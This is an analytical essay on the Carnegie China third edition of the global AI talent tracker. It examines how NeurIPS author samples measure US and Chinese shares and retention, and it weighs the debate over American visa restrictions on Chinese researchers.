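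Zegart and Johnston also argue that the United States is training researchers who then leave. Their 2026 update reports that 70% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, including most of the 13 who had spent five years or more in America. This is very weak evidence about American retention, because the sample consists of people who worked on a Chinese company's papers. It would exclude someone who went from Tsinghua to Stanford and then to OpenAI. NeurIPS authors are a much better sample for measuring retention, and most of those with American graduate training stayed in the United States.

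The studies are more convincing about China's own universities. Even allowing for errors, people with no recorded foreign experience made up about half of the staff behind models nearly as capable as the best American ones. A Chinese laboratory evidently doesn't need most of its staff to have trained in the United States. It is harder to say whether one could do as well without any American-trained staff, given DeepSeek's core team and Moonshot's American-trained founder.

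### The predicted surplus of technicians

Ma's forecast of too many technicians is still hard to judge, partly because he gave no date or numbers. An older CSET study of 6.8 million Chinese job postings suggests why he might be right. In the group covering most computing and mathematical occupations, only 36,000 postings mentioned specific AI skills, which is fewer than 16 for each of the roughly 2,300 AI programmes that China had opened by 2024. More promisingly for students on the new courses, employers asked for a bachelor's degree in about 53% of the technical AI postings, and many wanted fresh graduates. The sample didn't cover every job in China, though, and it predates the boom in language models.

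Ma and Yang wrote in 2026 that Chinese graduates were finding it easier to get jobs in the country's "booming AI industry", and gave this as a likely reason why more top researchers were staying. That doesn't contradict the forecast, because they were discussing people who publish at NeurIPS, and China could easily have a shortage of researchers and a surplus of technicians at the same time. Checking the forecast would require employment figures for graduates of the new programmes, which a conference count doesn't include.

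## The third edition at Carnegie China and Ma's case on visas, 2025 to 2026

After MacroPolo closed, Ma took the tracker to Carnegie China. He and Binyi Yang published the third edition on 23 September 2026, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* It was the first edition in which more of the researchers worked in China than in the United States.

### The new sample and its results

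NeurIPS 2025 accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Ma and Yang covered 10,280 people, or 40% of the conference's authors, compared with the 675 MacroPolo had looked up for the first edition. They could cover this many because researchers submit to the conference through OpenReview, where they enter their own degrees and jobs. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that Ma and Yang traced people with full career histories, used AI coding tools to process the data and had humans check the results.

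The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the main shares to one decimal place. The other figures are from the study itself.

| Measure | 2022, as restated | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Working in the United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| First degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-origin researchers who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin researchers in the US for each US-origin researcher in China | 46 | 30 |

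Only 13% had a first degree from the United States, though 89% of them worked there. South Korea had the second-highest retention rate, 77%, and Europe kept 60%. Peking University replaced Google as the leading institution. The National University of Singapore rose from 25th to 13th, while ETH Zurich and Oxford fell out of the ranking.

In 2025, 39.3% of all authors had taken their first degrees in China and were working there (calculated by multiplying China's share of origins by its retention rate). They made up nearly all of the 40.6% working in China. The same calculation can show what would have happened if only one of the two rates had changed since 2022.

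| Case | Origin share | Retention rate | Chinese-origin researchers in China, as a share of all authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 46% | 57% | 26.2% |
| More Chinese graduates, same retention | 57% | 57% | 32.5% |
| Same origins, higher retention | 46% | 69% | 31.7% |
| 2025 | 57% | 69% | 39.3% |

About half of the 13-point rise therefore comes from China producing more of the researchers, and half from China keeping more of them. Either change alone would probably have left the United States narrowly ahead. The split is approximate because the 2022 retention rate of 57% comes from a small sample. If that sample had 300 people, about 138 were of Chinese origin, and the rate has a margin of error of 8 points. Retention could then account for between a fifth and three-fifths of the rise.

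### Stocks of people, reported as moves

Ma and Yang also reported that the United States "saw a net gain of +2,145 researchers in 2025" and that China had a net loss of 1,729. These figures almost certainly compare where researchers took their first degrees with where they work now, rather than counting moves made during 2025. Someone who left Beijing for Berkeley in 1995 would therefore be part of the American gain. Of 10,280 researchers, about 5,860 (57%) took their first degrees in China and about 4,170 (40.6%) work there, a shortfall of roughly 1,690. The same calculation for the United States gives a surplus of about 2,180. Both results match the published figures to within the rounding of the percentages.

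The 30-to-1 ratio also can't show how many people return to China. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers in the United States, one researcher had moved from the United States to China. A Tsinghua graduate who takes a doctorate at Stanford and goes home to Beijing is on neither side of the ratio, because the tracker treats that person as a Chinese researcher working in China.

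The fall in the ratio from 46 to 30 doesn't mean much either. Chinese-origin researchers made up 38% of those at American institutions in the second edition, and Ma and Yang report a rise of 4 points. If the new figure is 42%, their sample has nearly 1,500 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States and about 50 American-origin researchers in China. For the 2022 sample, even with 675 people, a ratio of 46 to 1 implies only two or three American-origin researchers in China.

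IANS also credited Ma with saying that the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States had risen. Chinese-origin researchers did grow as a share of the American workforce, but the proportion of them working outside China fell from 43% to 31%.

### Whether China is really ahead

The third edition's figures for 2022 differ from those MacroPolo published. The second edition had 42% of researchers working in the United States and 28% in China, while the third has 46% and 27%, and its main text doesn't comment on the change. The third edition may have counted people by their employer's headquarters, as MacroPolo sometimes did, which raises the American total and lowers the Chinese one. This is a guess, but headquarters would be a convenient rule for OpenReview data, where people enter the name of an employer. Dropping people with incomplete histories wouldn't explain the change,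 because it would tend to raise both shares. With the original figures, the American share fell by 8 points instead of 12, but China still moved from well behind the United States to ahead of it.

A bigger worry is that people with full profiles may not be typical. MacroPolo drew a random sample and looked people up, whereas an OpenReview profile is complete only if the researcher chooses to fill it in. Students and recent graduates may be more likely than senior scientists at companies to list a first degree, and the newest researchers are disproportionately Chinese.

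Another count of institutions gives some reason to suspect that company researchers are missing from Ma and Yang's sample. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) analysed all the accepted papers for AI World, a European data project. KrASIA reported that their data put Tsinghua first, Google second and Peking University third. Ma and Yang have Peking first, Tsinghua second and South Korea's KAIST third, with Google lower down. Missing company researchers could explain the gap, but the rankings may also differ because a count of authorships can include a person with several papers more than once.

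China leads the United States by 6.4 points among the 40% of authors whom Ma and Yang traced. If the United States led by just over 4 points among the other 60%, the two countries would be level, and a slightly larger lead would put the United States ahead.

The Economist published its own count of NeurIPS authors in 2026. It found that half had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The Chinese news site iFeng's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026) gives the later figure as 51% and adds that nine of the ten universities where the most authors earned their first degrees were Chinese. Tsinghua accounted for 4% of authors and MIT for 1%.

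The two studies agree on the trend, but 51% is 6 points below Ma and Yang's figure. Sampling error is only about 1 point in a group of 10,280, so it can't explain the gap. If The Economist is right about origins, and Ma and Yang are right about where people of each origin end up, then about 37% of authors worked in China and 35% in the United States. It seems safest to say that the two countries were close to level in 2025, with China probably a little ahead, and that China had gained a lot of ground in three years.

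(A website calling itself MacroPolo Archive publishes incompatible figures under the tracker's name, including a claim that 72% of China-trained researchers work in the United States. Some press reports credit these figures to MacroPolo, and a policy handout from NSPC Batten (2026) repeats the 72%, but they don't belong to the series that Ma and his colleagues produced.)

### Who counts as elite

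Ma and Yang compare their "elite" researchers, meaning everyone with an accepted paper, to the Navy SEALs, but 25,677 people are too many to resemble a small corps of specialists. The conference has doubled in size since 2022 while remaining about as selective. It accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions, or 24.5%, by KrASIA's figures, compared with 25.6% in 2022. (Ma and Yang's higher total of 5,823 probably includes smaller tracks.)

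Here too, the number of authors working in the United States may have grown even though the American share fell. If authors increased in line with papers, about 60% more worked in the United States in 2025 than in 2022, while the number in China more than tripled.

China's lead appears to shrink as the group measured becomes more selective. According to iFeng, the research data company Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, or more than three to one. Among NeurIPS authors, the ratio is about 1.2 to one. The latest figures for oral authors are from 2022, when 57% worked in the United States and at most 12% in China. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 77 oral papers, so someone could check by hand where all their authors work. The results would be the most useful addition to the third edition, because China could be level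 with the United States across the whole conference and still be well behind among oral authors.

Even the oral papers would miss many people who build frontier models. OpenAI and its rivals keep much of their best work private, so researchers who join them and stop publishing disappear from the tracker. This probably makes the American share look too low, since the leading closed laboratories are American, and it makes the Chinese contribution to American AI harder to measure. iFeng reported, based on a leaked list, that half of the original team at Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China, but The Economist found that only 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university. The tracker's implied figure for American institutions, about 42%, lies between the two. Neither number is a good substitute for the tracker's, because a leaked list is weak evidence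 and contributor lists can include many people who aren't researchers.

### Ma's argument about people

Ma and Yang begin with Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's description of AI as five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. They argue that competition between the two countries is most visible in models and that, because elite researchers drive progress there, it is "essentially a proxy competition for talent".

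This is a stronger claim than Ma made in 2024, when he listed computing power and data alongside people. Ma and Yang's own findings count against it. If talent decided which country led in AI, a country with as many top researchers as its rival should have equally good models, yet they describe Chinese models as following close behind American ones. Chips are an obvious possible explanation for the gap. The makeup of the very top group of researchers is another, and the third edition doesn't provide enough evidence to tell which is right.

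Ma developed the case in a Washington Post article in November 2026, which iFeng summarised. One of his examples is Kaiming He, who studied at Tsinghua, took a doctorate in Hong Kong and joined Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. There he co-wrote the paper on ResNet, a way of training very deep neural networks. Nature found that the paper was the most cited research paper of this century. He is now a professor at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind. Fei-Fei Li, another example, grew up in Sichuan but took her first degree at Princeton, so the tracker would count her as American. Ma also notes that China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States. America can't easily match that, so Ma emphasises attracting people who already have such degrees.

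Ma and Yang cite tighter American visa rules, along with China's better job market, as a likely reason more Chinese researchers stay at home. According to The News International, Ma told reporters that pay at companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot was now "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's. Stan adds that Chinese AI and chip companies have been giving engineers shares to retain them.

The timing fits both explanations. Someone who started a doctorate in autumn 2020, just after the first restrictions, would have been finishing around the time of the 2025 conference. But the same students began during the pandemic and graduated into the boom that followed ChatGPT. Ma said in 2024 that he couldn't separate these causes, and it still can't be done from shares of people by country.

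The new data might show whether visas matter a lot. The American restrictions fall mainly on graduates of Chinese universities with military links, such as Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology. If visas matter a lot, retention should have risen faster among these graduates than among graduates of less affected universities. Carnegie China could test this with its sample, which includes nearly 6,000 Chinese-origin researchers.

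### China's trouble recruiting foreigners

Beijing has also tried to attract researchers from the rest of the world. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes recruiting them as a national priority, backed by a visa for scientists and lucrative research grants. Applicants for the new K visa don't need an invitation from a Chinese employer, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *全世界的年轻人，想去哪里做研究？* (2026).

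In the third edition, researchers with first degrees from other countries account for only about 1.3 percentage points of China's 40.6% share, or roughly 3% of the researchers working there. Some of them are probably Chinese citizens who went abroad for college. In the United States, about two-thirds of the researchers had first degrees from elsewhere. The K visa opened only in October 2025, months after authors had submitted their NeurIPS papers, so these figures are a baseline for the policy and can't show whether it works.

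China may instead try to keep people by stopping them from leaving. The News International reports that since 15 September 2026 China has restricted exit for people who violate export controls. A higher retention rate in the next edition might therefore be weaker evidence that people want to stay in China than the rise to 69% was.

### The 2020 proclamation and the case for restrictions

Ma wants Washington to rescind the proclamation that President Trump issued in May 2020. It bars Chinese citizens from entering on student or exchange visas for graduate study or research if they have ties to organisations that support "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. The proclamation exempts undergraduates, and the Biden administration kept it in force. According to iFeng, Ma's reason is that America's rapid progress at the frontier of AI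 depends heavily on top talent from China.

Such a change could raise the US share of the world's NeurIPS authors by at most nearly 7 percentage points, enough to put the United States back in the lead. That estimate assumes that visa limits explain the whole rise in Chinese retention since 2022, and that everyone who stayed home would otherwise have gone to America. The real effect must be smaller, because better jobs in China explain some of the rise, and the proclamation was already in force in 2022. Rescinding it would also work slowly, through new students, since Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up of the 2019 authors found that few established researchers had moved back to China.

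It is one of several barriers. Huxiu reports that the Department of Homeland Security has set a charge of $100,000 for foreign graduates who want to use Optional Practical Training. Stan reports that the Trump administration has also proposed a fee of $103,265 for new H-1B visas, the main route for skilled workers. By Huxiu's figures, student visas have fallen by 23% and international applications to American doctoral programmes for 2026–27 by 21%. Those figures cover all fields and nationalities. But a Chinese student deciding where to do a doctorate will consider all these barriers together, and the proclamation may no longer be the largest deterrent.

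Supporters of restrictions worry about theft. *If China targeted our elections, why reward it with 600,000 student visas?* (2026), a Fox News opinion piece reposted by ChinaTechNews, argued that universities offer "enormous espionage opportunities" and called for major cuts in Chinese student visas. The administration likewise cited national security and visa fraud when it tightened student visa rules that July, as Quaggin reported in *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students* (2026). Supporters also worry that America is training its rival's workforce. In *Trump's Crackdown on Chinese Students Ignores a Startling New Reality*, Allen and Wong Leung quote Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman, calling such training "absurd".

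On the second worry, the tracker shows that most Chinese researchers who trained in the United States have stayed, which the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours foreign-policy restraint, calls a "capture effect". Refusing to train people also does less to hold China back now that it can train them itself. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the Hoover Institution's study of DeepSeek similarly concluded that visa curbs and export controls alone can't close the gap. However, comparable pay could draw more American-trained researchers back to China, and Gallagher's objection would be much stronger if half of new Chinese doctoral graduates went home.

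The tracker provides almost no evidence about theft. It counts people who publish openly, whereas the damage from espionage depends on a few cases that could be very harmful, such as someone copying a frontier model's weights. The proclamation at least targets a group whose risk is plausibly higher than average, so the large contribution of Chinese researchers as a whole doesn't settle whether to admit this group. But the proclamation is too broad. ChinaFile's *The Right Way to Bring Chinese STEM Talent Back to the U.S* (2021) accepted that some of the first Trump administration's measures addressed legitimate concerns about technology transfer, but found them often far broader than necessary. Many of China's strongest technical universities do some defence research, and a degree from one is weak evidence of what a particular student worked on. Ma's evidence makes a good case for narrowing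 the rule to people with direct military ties. Rescinding it outright would also require confidence that ordinary visa screening can catch those people, which depends on the security services and can't be judged from data on talent.
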